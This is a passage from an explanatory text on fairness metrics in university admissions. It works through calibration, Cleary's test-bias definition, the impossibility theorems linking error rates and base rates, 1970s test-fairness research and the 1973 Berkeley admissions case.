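For example, suppose skill has mean 0 and variance 1, with *P* = 4 in group A and *P* = 1 in group B. If the groups are the same size and the school admits 10% of all applicants, it admits about 12.6% of group A and 7.4% of group B. An applicant whose skill is two standard deviations above the mean has a 93% chance of admission in group A and a 48% chance in group B.

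Garg and colleagues prove that this happens at any school that admits fewer than half its applicants. The students admitted from group B are also less skilled on average than those from group A, because the school misses many of group B's best applicants. In the numerical example, admitted students from A average 1.47 standard deviations above the mean, and those from B average 1.34. An auditor who compared how the two groups did after enrolment might think the school had favoured group B.

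The school in the model can correct systematic bias because it knows each applicant's group. In one simulation, a school that ignored group membership when reading the records treated equally skilled applicants even more unequally. American universities that are not allowed to consider race are closer to that second school, at least where race affects how informative the records are.

### Collecting more information

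Reich proves that when qualification rates differ and predictions are uncertain, there are only two ways to avoid a lower true positive rate for the group with fewer qualified members. One is to give the group a larger share of places than its share of qualified applicants. Equal opportunity does this in the example pool, where group B has 45% of the future successes and gets 48% of the places. The other is to predict the group's outcomes more accurately. Reich proposes doing this by gathering additional data about disadvantaged applicants, a policy called "Affirmative Information".

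Suppose the university in the example interviews the 400 people in group B who scored 0.6 and finds that half of them have a 90% chance of success and half a 30% chance. There are now 800 applicants with a score of 0.9 for the 600 places. The university can admit 330 from group A and 270 from group B, which makes both true positive rates 45%, and still expect 540 successes. Before the interviews, equal opportunity reduced the expected number of successes by 26 because the university did not know which applicants in group B were the strong ones.

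Interviews are rarely that revealing, and they cost money. A university would also probably break American law if it demanded extra evidence only from applicants of one race. It could instead ask everyone for the records that reveal most about applicants from unfamiliar schools. Supporters of standardised tests defend them on these grounds, and a University of California task force reported in 2020 that test scores were better predictors for under-represented groups.

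But requiring a test can exclude the people it should help. Garg and colleagues cite research finding that for every ten poor American students with college-ready scores on the SAT or ACT, another five would have reached that level but took neither test. In their basic model, if everyone can take the test, dropping it lowers the average skill of the students admitted from both groups. If some people cannot take it, dropping it raises group B's share of the class only when the fraction of B with access is below a threshold that depends on how informative the other records are and on the other group's access to the test. Several states have reduced this conflict between information and access by paying for the tests and giving them to all public school students at more convenient times.

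## Calibration: whether a score means the same in every group

A single cut-off is a common standard only if the score means the same thing in every group. Calibration within groups is the metric for this. Among applicants with the same score, the same share must succeed in every group, and that share must equal the score:

successes among the group's applicants with score *s* ÷ all the group's applicants with score *s* = *s*

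The example pool is calibrated by construction. For example, of the applicants who scored 0.9, 360 of 400 in group A and 180 of 200 in group B would succeed, which is 90% in both.

If half of the people in group B who scored 0.6 succeeded, the model would overpredict for B at that score. If 70% succeeded, it would underpredict, and a shared cut-off would in effect be stricter for B than for A.

Predictive parity is a related metric that covers only the people admitted. It holds when every group has the same success rate:

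success rate = admitted applicants in the group who succeed ÷ all admitted applicants in the group

With a cut-off of 0.9, the example pool has predictive parity because everyone admitted has a 90% chance of success. Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity, however. With unlimited places and a cut-off of 0.6, the success rate is 75% in A and 70% in B because the two groups' scores are distributed differently above the cut-off (infra-marginality).

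### Cleary's definition of test bias

Researchers were checking admissions tests for this problem long before anyone used machine learning. In *Test Bias* (1966), T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, examined whether the test predicted college grades equally well for Black and White students. She published the study as a journal article in 1968.

The method starts with a regression line, an equation that gives the expected grade average for each test score:

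predicted grade = *a* + *b* × test score

The researcher fits one line to all students and then looks at the errors in each group. Cleary defined a test as biased for a group if the predictions are consistently too high or too low for its members. Cleary added that the word "biased" may suggest unfairness, particularly when the predictions are too low. The definition applies calibration to a numerical outcome, using average grades instead of the share of students who succeed.

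Finding enough Black students to study was difficult. Administrators at integrated colleges tended to overestimate how many they had, and when Cleary's team counted, some colleges had too few for the analysis. Most colleges also kept no record of race. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) recounts that Cleary relied on an admissions office, class photographs and a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

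Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and White students at the two eastern colleges in the study. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed and the common line overpredicted Black students' grades, so by Cleary's definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favour there. Cleary acknowledged that three colleges were too few for general conclusions.

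### Later findings

Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 integrated institutions, looking particularly at whether equations suited to White students would underpredict Black students' grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that larger studies later found that the SAT instead overpredicted Black students' grades. The tests have usually underpredicted women's grades, since women have tended to earn somewhat better college grades than men with the same scores.

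Recent results come from ACT, which runs the other main American admissions test and so has an interest in the answer. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, Sanchez (2025) studied 4,711 students who finished high school in 2021 and enrolled at ten public universities in one southern state. Sanchez fitted models to 70% of the students to predict whether a student would average at least a C in the first year, then tested the models on the other 30%.

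Among students whom the models expected to reach a C average, the share who did so was similar across races, sexes and income bands. "Similar" meant that one group's share divided by another's was between 0.8 and 1.25, a tolerance borrowed from the four-fifths rule. This test is loose, because if 90% of one group's predicted successes came true, a group with 72% would still pass. It also combines everyone above the cut-off, so overprediction at one score and underprediction at another could cancel out.

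For women, every metric Sanchez computed was within the tolerance. But all the models used the student's sex as an input, so they could correct for any tendency of the test to underpredict women's grades. The result therefore applies to the whole model and not to the test.

False positive rates did differ in some of the models. Among students who fell short of a C average, the model that used high-school grades, ACT scores and race had more often predicted a C average or better for White students than for Black students. False positive rates were also higher for students from families with incomes above $100,000 a year than for those from families with incomes below $36,000. Gaps like these can appear even when the scores are well calibrated.

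Overprediction may help an applicant get in, but it can hurt a student who needs support. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023) examined two models for community colleges, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion. With either model, Black students at risk of failing could receive less help than White students at lower risk if a college helps the students with the lowest predicted chances and the model overpredicts for Black students.

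### Family background at selective colleges

Several of the most selective American colleges have brought back test requirements that they dropped during the pandemic. According to *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025), Dartmouth cited two studies of the Ivy League and similar colleges. Both found that test scores predicted success in college more accurately than high-school grades did.

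That alone does not establish calibration, because a test can predict college grades well overall and still overpredict them for students from rich families and underpredict them for students from poor ones. But one of the two studies, by John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine, also compared students by family background. Students with similar test scores earned similar college grades whatever their background, and the scores did not underpredict grades for those from less advantaged families.

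This is good evidence against the idea that a poor student who scores 1,400 on the SAT is as able as a rich student who scores 1,500, at least as measured by college grades. But it covers only students who were admitted. If these colleges chose their poorer students partly for strengths that test scores don't measure, rejected applicants with the same scores might have done worse.

Making tests optional creates its own calibration problem, because the college has to fill in missing scores. Sirolly and colleagues simulated this with data on nearly 550,000 applicants from 2012 to 2020. They assumed that colleges would assign anyone who withheld a score the average score of applicants with the same high-school grades. Applicants would then report a score only if it was above that average, so the assigned score would be too high for everyone who withheld theirs.

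Black and Hispanic applicants had lower SAT scores on average than other applicants with the same high-school grades, so they gained more from the substitution. Their share of admitted students rose by 5 to 10% in relative terms at the more selective colleges. At the most selective colleges, the average SAT score of admitted students fell by up to 10 points.

### How an unreliable test overpredicts

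A test can overpredict for one group without being easier for that group, because random error is enough. An applicant's observed score is a true score, the average they would get over many sittings, plus or minus luck on the day. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. If it is the same in each group, the best estimate for an applicant is

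expected true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose the reliability is 0.8, one group averages 500 and another averages 600. An applicant with an observed score of 600 has an expected true score of 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 500 = 580 in the first group and 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 600 = 600 in the second. In the first group, more people have true scores a little below 600 than a little above it, so an observed 600 is more often above the applicant's true score than below it.

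If grades depend on true scores in the same way for everyone, students from the lower-scoring group will earn lower grades than students from the other group with the same observed score. A university that fitted its equation to the higher-scoring group would overpredict the lower-scoring group's grades by the equivalent of 20 points at every score. If it fitted one equation to both groups, it would overpredict grades for the lower-scoring group and underpredict them for the other, each by less than 20 points. With a reliability of 0.95, the gap would be only 5 points.

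By Cleary's definition, this test is biased in favour of the lower-scoring group, even though luck averages out to zero in both groups. The university could remove the bias by replacing each observed score with the expected true score, so that equal scores predict equal grades. But equally able applicants would then no longer get equal scores on average. If two applicants, one from each group, both have a true score of 600, their uncorrected scores would each average 600 over many sittings. After the correction, the applicant from the lower-scoring group would average 580 and the other would still average 600.

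Cleary's definition also tolerates larger group differences in worse tests. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington restated it in terms of correlations, as Hutchinson and Mitchell describe. Under suitable assumptions about how scores and grades vary, a test is unbiased in Cleary's sense if

correlation of group with test score = correlation of group with grades ÷ correlation of test score with grades

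If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with grades, a test that has a correlation of 0.8 with grades must have a correlation of 0.25 with group membership to count as unbiased. If the test's correlation with grades is only 0.4, its correlation with group membership must be 0.5. The worse a test predicts grades, the wider the gap between the groups' scores must be.

Overprediction can have causes other than random error in the test. Black students may face difficulties at college that lower their grades and do not appear in their applications, or the grading itself may be unfair. The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in the early 1970s that this kind of analysis treats grades as a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased against Black students, but less so than college grades, which would look like overprediction.

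### Race-blind and race-aware predictions

A model without data on group membership has to give identical records the same score, even if those records predict different outcomes in different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example from criminal justice. When a man and a woman have similar criminal records, the man is usually more likely to commit another violent crime, so a gender-neutral score can overstate the risk for women. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for women and men for this reason.

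Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the same idea on college admissions. They used a national survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000, and selected 4,274 White and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. Their models estimated the risk that a student's college grade average would be below 2.75, a little under a B. The inputs included high-school grades, courses, activities and the survey's own tests in reading, mathematics, science and history. About 18% of the White students and 31% of the Black students had averages below 2.75.

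The researchers compared three models. The first had no information about race. The second used race to adjust the inputs so that each had the same average for Black and White students. The third used race in making the prediction. For each model, they simulated a university that admits half of the sample by ranking Black and White students separately and taking those with the lowest predicted risk from each list. They varied the number of places for Black students. The table shows how large the Black share of the class could be if 14% of the class had grade averages below 2.75.

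| Model | Black share of the admitted class |
|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted to equal averages | 11% |
| Race-aware | 19% |

The race-aware model did better because high-school records predicted college grades differently for Black and White students. The race-blind model had to use one set of weights for both groups, and it ranked many Black students in the wrong order. It put some in the ninth of ten risk bands, while the race-aware model put those same students in the safest band.

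Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a preference for fairness should change how a university uses its predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs, but should not change the predictions themselves. Their reasoning is that however many places a university wants to give a group, it will do best by offering them to the members most likely to succeed. It therefore needs the most accurate ranking within each group, and leaving out useful information can only make that ranking worse. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), by the same four researchers, restates this as a general principle that equity preferences alone give no reason to change how a model extracts information from data.

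The argument is sound if the university can set cut-offs by group. If it must use a single cut-off, a model that includes race could reduce the number of Black students it admits. Such a model will lower Black students' predicted grades where a common equation overpredicts them, as at Cleary's southwestern college. American universities can no longer use race as an input or to set cut-offs, but they could still apply the principle to family income or type of school.

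The size of the gain in the simulation is also a poor guide to what a selective university could expect. Counting each student once, Black students made up 9.9% of the sample, so they could fill at most about 20% of a class half the size of the sample. A share of 19% therefore means admitting nearly all of them, whereas the race-blind model admitted about a third of them. At a university that admits one applicant in ten, the result would depend much more on ranking the strongest Black applicants correctly, and 469 students is a small sample for learning to do that.

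In Sanchez's study, the regression without race was about as fair as the one with it, and slightly fairer to Black students on some metrics. The way the models used race may explain much of the contrast with the 2018 result. In Sanchez's regression, race raised or lowered the predictions for a whole group without changing the order of students within it. In the 2018 study, the race-aware model changed the order of the Black students. The studies also predicted different outcomes, and a C average is a much lower bar than a 2.75 average.

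Even when race-aware prediction works, there is also the objection that two applicants with identical files would get different scores because of their race, and one might lose a place as a result. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, call using such data as predictors in education "a questionable choice", although others have proposed it as a way to make models fairer.

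### A calibrated score can still discriminate

A score can be perfectly calibrated and contain almost no information. Suppose the university keeps the original scores for group A in the example pool, but gives all 1,000 applicants in group B their group average, 0.54, ignoring everything else it knows about them. Since 540 of those 1,000 would succeed, their scores are calibrated.

The university now admits the 400 people in A who scored 0.9 and fills the other 200 places by lottery from the 400 in A who scored 0.6. The cut-off is 0.6, so nobody from group B gets in, including the 200 with a 90% chance of success.

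A smaller change is harder to notice. Suppose the university merges only the top two scores in group B. Of the 600 people affected, 420 would succeed, so all 600 get a score of 0.7, and the scores are still calibrated. After admitting the 400 people in group A who scored 0.9, the university fills the remaining 200 places by lottery among those 600.

| | Original scores | Top two scores in B merged | One score for all of B |
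|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Admitted from A | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Admitted from B | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Admitted from B's strongest 200 | 200 | about 67 | 0 |
| Expected successes | 540 | 500 | 480 |

Merging the scores doesn't change either group's admission rate, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity and calibration would see no difference. Yet about 133 of the strongest applicants in B would lose their places to weaker applicants from their own group. An auditor who also checked predictive parity would find that only 70% of the students admitted from B would succeed, compared with 90% of those from A, but could easily misread that gap as a sign that the university had been too lenient with B.

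Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this kind of scoring to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank could base its risk scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority borrowers in the same neighbourhood defaulted at similar rates, the scores would be calibrated, yet the bank could use them to refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas. An inexperienced designer can cause the same problem by leaving out an important predictor. A university would do something similar if it scored applicants by their high schools' past results and gave little weight to each applicant's own record there.

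In all these examples, the coarse scores also mean that the university admits fewer successful students, or the bank gets fewer good customers, so an institution that cared only about results would have a reason to fix them. Kasy (2024) objects in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from what is most profitable for the decision-maker and leave out the interests of disadvantaged groups. The original scores in the example pool, for example, are calibrated and give the university as many successes as it can get, but group B still receives only a third of the places.

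An auditor who suspects that scores are too coarse can train a second model on everything in the applicants' files and check whether it separates strong applicants from weak ones better than the university's model does. This requires access to the data as well as the scores. Rambachan and colleagues argue that regulators should make organisations disclose their algorithms but otherwise let them train models as they like. Disclosure would expose a university that had merged group B's scores on purpose, but it would help less if the university had never collected the information that distinguishes B's strongest applicants from the rest.

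## Why the metrics conflict

With a single cut-off, the example pool has predictive parity but unequal admission rates and unequal error rates. The scores are exactly right, so these differences come from arithmetic, not from bad predictions. For a group with a given base rate, the true positive rate and the success rate of admitted applicants together determine the false positive rate.

### The equation that links the rates

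Take a group of *N* applicants with base rate *p*, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of its admitted applicants who succeed. The group has *pN* applicants who would succeed, and the university admits TPR × *pN* of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. It also admits FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* of the applicants who would not succeed, where FPR is the false positive rate. For every admitted student who succeeds, (1 − PPV)/PPV do not, so

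FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* = TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

FPR = TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The last factor is the group's odds of success. With the single cut-off, both groups in the example pool fit the equation:

| | TPR | (1 − PPV)/PPV | *p*/(1 − *p*) | FPR (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.545 | 0.111 | 1.941 | 0.118 |
| Group B | 0.333 | 0.111 | 1.174 | 0.043 |

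If both groups had the same TPR and the same PPV, the false positive rate in A would have to be 1.941 ÷ 1.174 = 1.65 times the rate in B. The university could do this by admitting 330 people from A, about 86 of them from the middle score band, and the 270 highest scorers from B. Both groups would then have a TPR of 41% and a PPV of 82%, but the false positive rates would be 17.3% in A and 10.4% in B.

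### Two theorems and their exceptions

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that it had predictive parity, and both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so at any cut-off with predictive parity, the two groups had to have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

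Chouldechova's theorem is that a decision rule with predictive parity cannot have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates if base rates differ. The equation leaves one way out apart from equal base rates, which is for PPV to be 100%, so that nobody admitted fails. (A rule that admits nobody who would succeed also escapes, but no university would want it.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that applicants who would succeed have the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of applicants who would not succeed. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

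The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of applicants who would succeed and *x* the average score of those who would not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*

This rearranges to

*x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) differ, the only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, meaning that everyone who would succeed gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. In the example pool, applicants who would succeed have an average score of 0.736 in group A and 0.633 in group B, while the other applicants average 0.512 in A and 0.430 in B.

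Equal base rates make it possible for the metrics to agree but don't guarantee it, because a model can still be much less accurate for one group. Kleinberg and colleagues show only that some score satisfies all three conditions, and their example gives everybody the same score.

A designer might try to create the exception by resampling the training data until the recorded base rates match, but this doesn't change the applicants themselves. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study.

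### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a weaker combination of conditions is possible. A calibrated score can also satisfy one condition on errors, such as equal average scores across groups among applicants who would not succeed. Adding a second, different condition on errors again requires perfect prediction.

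If nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the larger errors, equalizing even one type of error between the groups requires making the other group's predictions worse. Pleiss and colleagues propose a method that picks members of the better-predicted group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. They prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error, and they find the result troubling because the model ignores information about people chosen at random.

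In the example pool, applicants who would not succeed have a lower average score in group B than in group A. To equalise those averages, the university would have to give a randomly chosen 74% of group B a score of 0.54. Only about 52 of B's 200 strongest applicants would keep their score of 0.9. Among applicants who would succeed, the gap between the groups' average scores would widen from 0.10 to 0.17.

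Equalising the average scores of future successes instead is impossible here. Even if everyone in group A got the group's base rate of 0.66 as their score, its future successes would still average more than the 0.633 in group B. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalise the average scores of defendants who did not reoffend.

These limits apply to scores. A university can keep its scores calibrated and still equalise the error rates of its decisions by treating the same score differently in different groups. It then gives up predictive parity and a common standard for applicants with the same score.

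### Equal admission rates conflict with equal error rates too

A group's admission rate combines its two error-related rates:

admission rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's admission rate from the other's gives

gap in admission rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Equalised odds and demographic parity can therefore hold together only if base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. When TPR equals FPR, applicants who would succeed are no more likely to be admitted than those who would not. A lottery for the 600 places would meet this condition by giving every applicant a 30% chance, but it would produce 360 successes instead of 540.

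Perfect prediction resolves the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but not the one between equalised odds and demographic parity. A perfect model that admitted half of each group's future successes would satisfy equalised odds, yet it would admit 33% of group A and 27% of group B. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on equal admission rates. That check requires outcome data, which an auditor does not otherwise need to assess demographic parity.

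*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) adds the last conflict. When base rates differ, no calibrated score can have the same distribution in both groups, because each group's average score must match its own base rate. A university can still equalise admission rates at one particular pair of cut-offs, as in the example pool, but the groups' score distributions will still differ.

### Four policies compared

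Each policy in the table fills all 600 places and admits as many future successes as its condition allows.

| A / B | Single cut-off | Equal rates | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 400 / 200 | 300 / 300 | 314 / 286 | 319 / 281 |
| Admission rate | 40.0% / 20.0% | 30.0% / 30.0% | 31.4% / 28.6% | 31.9% / 28.1% |
| True positive rate | 54.5% / 33.3% | 40.9% / 44.4% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 42.4% / 42.4% |
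| False positive rate | 11.8% / 4.3% | 8.8% / 13.0% | 9.2% / 11.8% | 11.4% / 11.4% |
| Success among those admitted | 90% / 90% | 90% / 80% | 90% / 81% | 88% / 81% |
| Expected successes, both groups | 540 | 510 | 514 | 509 |

The equalised-odds column comes from two constraints. The pool has 1,200 people who would succeed and 800 who would not, so filling the places at common rates means

1,200 × TPR + 800 × FPR = 600

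The other constraint is how well the scores can separate applicants in group B. If the university admits all 200 people in B with a score of 0.9 and *z* of those with 0.6, then

TPR = (180 + 0.6*z*)/540 and FPR = (20 + 0.4*z*)/460

Solving these gives *z* ≈ 81, a true positive rate of 42.4% and a false positive rate of 11.4%.

In group A, the university could reach a true positive rate of 53% at the same false positive rate. To match B, it has to select A's applicants less accurately than it could. It could make the swap described earlier, rejecting about 105 of A's strongest applicants and admitting about 23 from the middle band, or it could reject about 93 of the strongest and admit about 12 with a score of 0.3. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes the general case, in which each group has a region of achievable error rates and equal rates are possible wherever the regions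 overlap. The metric gives the university no basis for choosing which of A's strong applicants to reject.

### The same conflict in the 1970s

Researchers who studied educational tests had found most of these conflicts by 1976. They started from Cleary's definition, under which a test is biased if it overpredicts or underpredicts a group's grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace how the number of criteria grew.

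In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed comparing the number of people a university admits from each group with the number who would succeed:

admitted applicants in the group ÷ applicants in the group who would succeed

With a single cut-off, this ratio is 0.61 in group A and 0.37 in B. To equalise it, the university would admit 330 people from A and 270 from B and could expect 519 successes. The ratio equals TPR ÷ PPV. Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs and predictive parity requires equal PPVs, so equalising the ratio generally satisfies neither. Here the true positive rates are 45% in A and 41% in B, and the success rates among those admitted are 90% and 82%. Thorndike saw that treating individuals by their predicted results would always conflict with a standard based on each group's actual results.

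The same year, Richard Darlington expressed the competing ideas, including Cleary's definition, as correlations. Suppose college grades have a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Each of Darlington's four definitions then requires a different correlation between group membership and test scores. The modern equivalents in the table assume that the variables jointly follow a bell curve.

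| Definition | Required correlation of group with test score | Modern equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | Equal grades at equal scores |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | None |
| No link between group and score among people with equal grades | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Equalised odds |
| No correlation at all | 0 | Demographic parity |

The top three agree only if the test predicts grades perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with grades, the same two exceptions that both Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. found more than four decades later. Thorndike's value always lies between the two neighbouring ones, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

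In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick reviewed the criteria proposed up to then in a 1976 special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. They also considered what researchers now call equalised odds, but dismissed it partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it doesn't. In the last column of the four-policy table, for example, equalised odds holds with base rates of 66% and 54%.

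Research on these definitions seems to have stopped almost immediately after the special issue. The mathematics could show that the criteria disagreed, but not which one a university should use. Linn wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and wanted people to argue about them openly. Petersen and Novick thought group parity could sanction the discrimination it was meant to correct. They wanted institutions to state how much they valued equal opportunity and reducing disadvantage, then choose the policy with the highest expected value. Novick and others also worried that the search for a fair formula was obscuring the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people.

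Meanwhile, test designers turned to the more tractable question of whether people of equal ability from different groups had the same chance of answering a test item correctly. They usually measured ability by the score on the whole test, so they no longer needed to wait for college grades or defend them as a fair standard. They could use this method to find odd items, but not to decide how many people to admit from each group. In 2001, Cole called the results of the earlier research "ultimately disappointing".

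In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking test-takers against others in their own ethnic group, which in effect set separate cut-offs. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

### How large the conflict is in practice

The theorems rule out exact equality, which no audit of real data would find even without them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but this does not determine how close to equality is acceptable.

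Smola and Smola put a number on it. For a calibrated score, at least one of the two gaps in average scores (among people who would succeed, or among those who would not) must be as large as

gap in base rates × average prediction error

The prediction error is the distance between an applicant's score and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This error averages 0.396 in group B, so the minimum is 0.12 × 0.396, or about 0.05. The actual gaps are 0.10 and 0.08.

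For decisions, their bound on the conflict between equal admission rates and equal error rates is also small here. When admission rates are equal, at least one error rate must differ between the groups by at least 3.9 percentage points, and the larger actual gap is 4.2 points. The single cut-off produces a 20-point gap in admission rates and a 21-point gap in true positive rates. Most of the disparity under the single cut-off therefore comes from admitting the highest scores first, and the university could remove that part if it were willing to have fewer admitted students succeed.

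In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the theorems have made people too pessimistic. They counted the combinations of PPV, true positive rate and false positive rate that two groups could have if each measure only had to match within a tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many combinations when the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, particularly if both were near 50%.

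They then used an optimisation program to search five datasets, including the results of Ukraine's 2021 university entrance examinations, for actual classes of a given size in which all three measures nearly matched. The program found a solution for at least one class size in 29 of 32 cases. For mathematics, where the base rates were 40% for rural students and 28% for urban students, it could select anywhere from 5% to 90% of the students. For German, where the base rates were 27% and 9%, it found no solution.

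This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program was given everyone's outcome, while an admissions office has only the scores. The researchers required 30% of the people the program selected to be errors, and let it choose which errors to make in each group. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that makes such selections is a separate problem.

The example pool allows a fairer test because the university there has to work from scores. Suppose it admits 314 people with a score of 0.9 and 24 with 0.6 from group A, and 200 with 0.9 and 62 with 0.6 from group B. The true positive rates are 45.0% and 40.2%, the false positive rates 12.1% and 9.7%, and the success rates among those admitted 87.9% and 82.9%. All three gaps are below five points, so Bell and colleagues are right that the metrics can nearly agree when base rates differ moderately. But the university can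 expect 514 successes, no more than under exact equal opportunity, and it still rejects 86 of group A's strongest applicants while admitting 24 weaker ones from the same group.

The metrics can come closer to agreeing when a university has few places, because admitting only the safest candidates raises the PPV. If the base rates stay at 66% and 54%, but in both groups 99% of admitted students succeed and the true positive rate is 40%, the equation gives false positive rates of 0.8% and 0.5%. Their ratio is still 1.65, but they differ by only about 0.3 percentage points.

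The choice of label also matters. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, the base rates of under-represented minorities and other applicants were much closer when waitlisted applicants also counted as positive. That change lowers the ratio of the groups' odds, which drives the false positive rates apart in the equation, from about 6 to 1.5. The university can therefore make the conflict much milder or much worse by choosing what the model predicts.

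## Comparing applicants with similar records

Demographic parity compares all the applicants in one group with all those in another, however different their grades. Conditional parity compares only applicants with similar records. It holds when, for every record *r*,

admission rate of group A's applicants with record *r* = admission rate of group B's applicants with record *r*

In the example pool, the single cut-off satisfies conditional parity if we treat the model's score as the applicant's record. The university admits everyone with a score of 0.9 in both groups and nobody else. Equalising admission rates violates conditional parity, because the university then admits all of group B's applicants who score 0.9 but only 75% of group A's, and 25% of group B's applicants who score 0.6 but none of group A's.

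Someone has to decide which factors belong in the record. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, call these factors "admissible". They leave the choice to the person running the test, because it depends on social norms and cannot be determined from the data. Most arguments about conditional parity are about which factors to include.

The metric needs no information about how students did later, only the university's decisions and the files behind them. That suits a court or a government agency investigating past decisions. But few applicants have identical files, so investigators usually fit a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of admission:

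ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × test score + *c* × grades + … + *g* × group

Here *p* is the applicant's chance of admission, *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, and "group" is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. If *g* is zero, group membership does not help predict admission when the other factors are equal. Otherwise, membership multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>*g*</sup>, the odds ratio.

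Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Tripling the odds raises a 10% chance of admission to 25%, and a 60% chance to 82%. Researchers therefore often report an average marginal effect as well. They predict each group member's chance of admission once with the group variable switched on and once with it off, then average the differences.

### Berkeley in 1973

For the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied to graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap much too large to be due to chance. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men.

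The textbook *Statistics*, by David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves, made the figures for the six largest departments famous:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
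| **All six** | **2,691** | **45%** | **1,835** | **30%** |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and were three or four percentage points behind in the other two, but across all six they were 14 points behind. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted almost two-thirds of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

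This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses when the data are split into subgroups. It can happen when the subgroups differ both in their admission rates and in their mix of men and women. One way to remove the effect of the mix is to apply each sex's admission rates to the same set of applicants. If men and women had both applied to the six departments in the same proportions as the whole pool, 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted.

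### When to adjust for department

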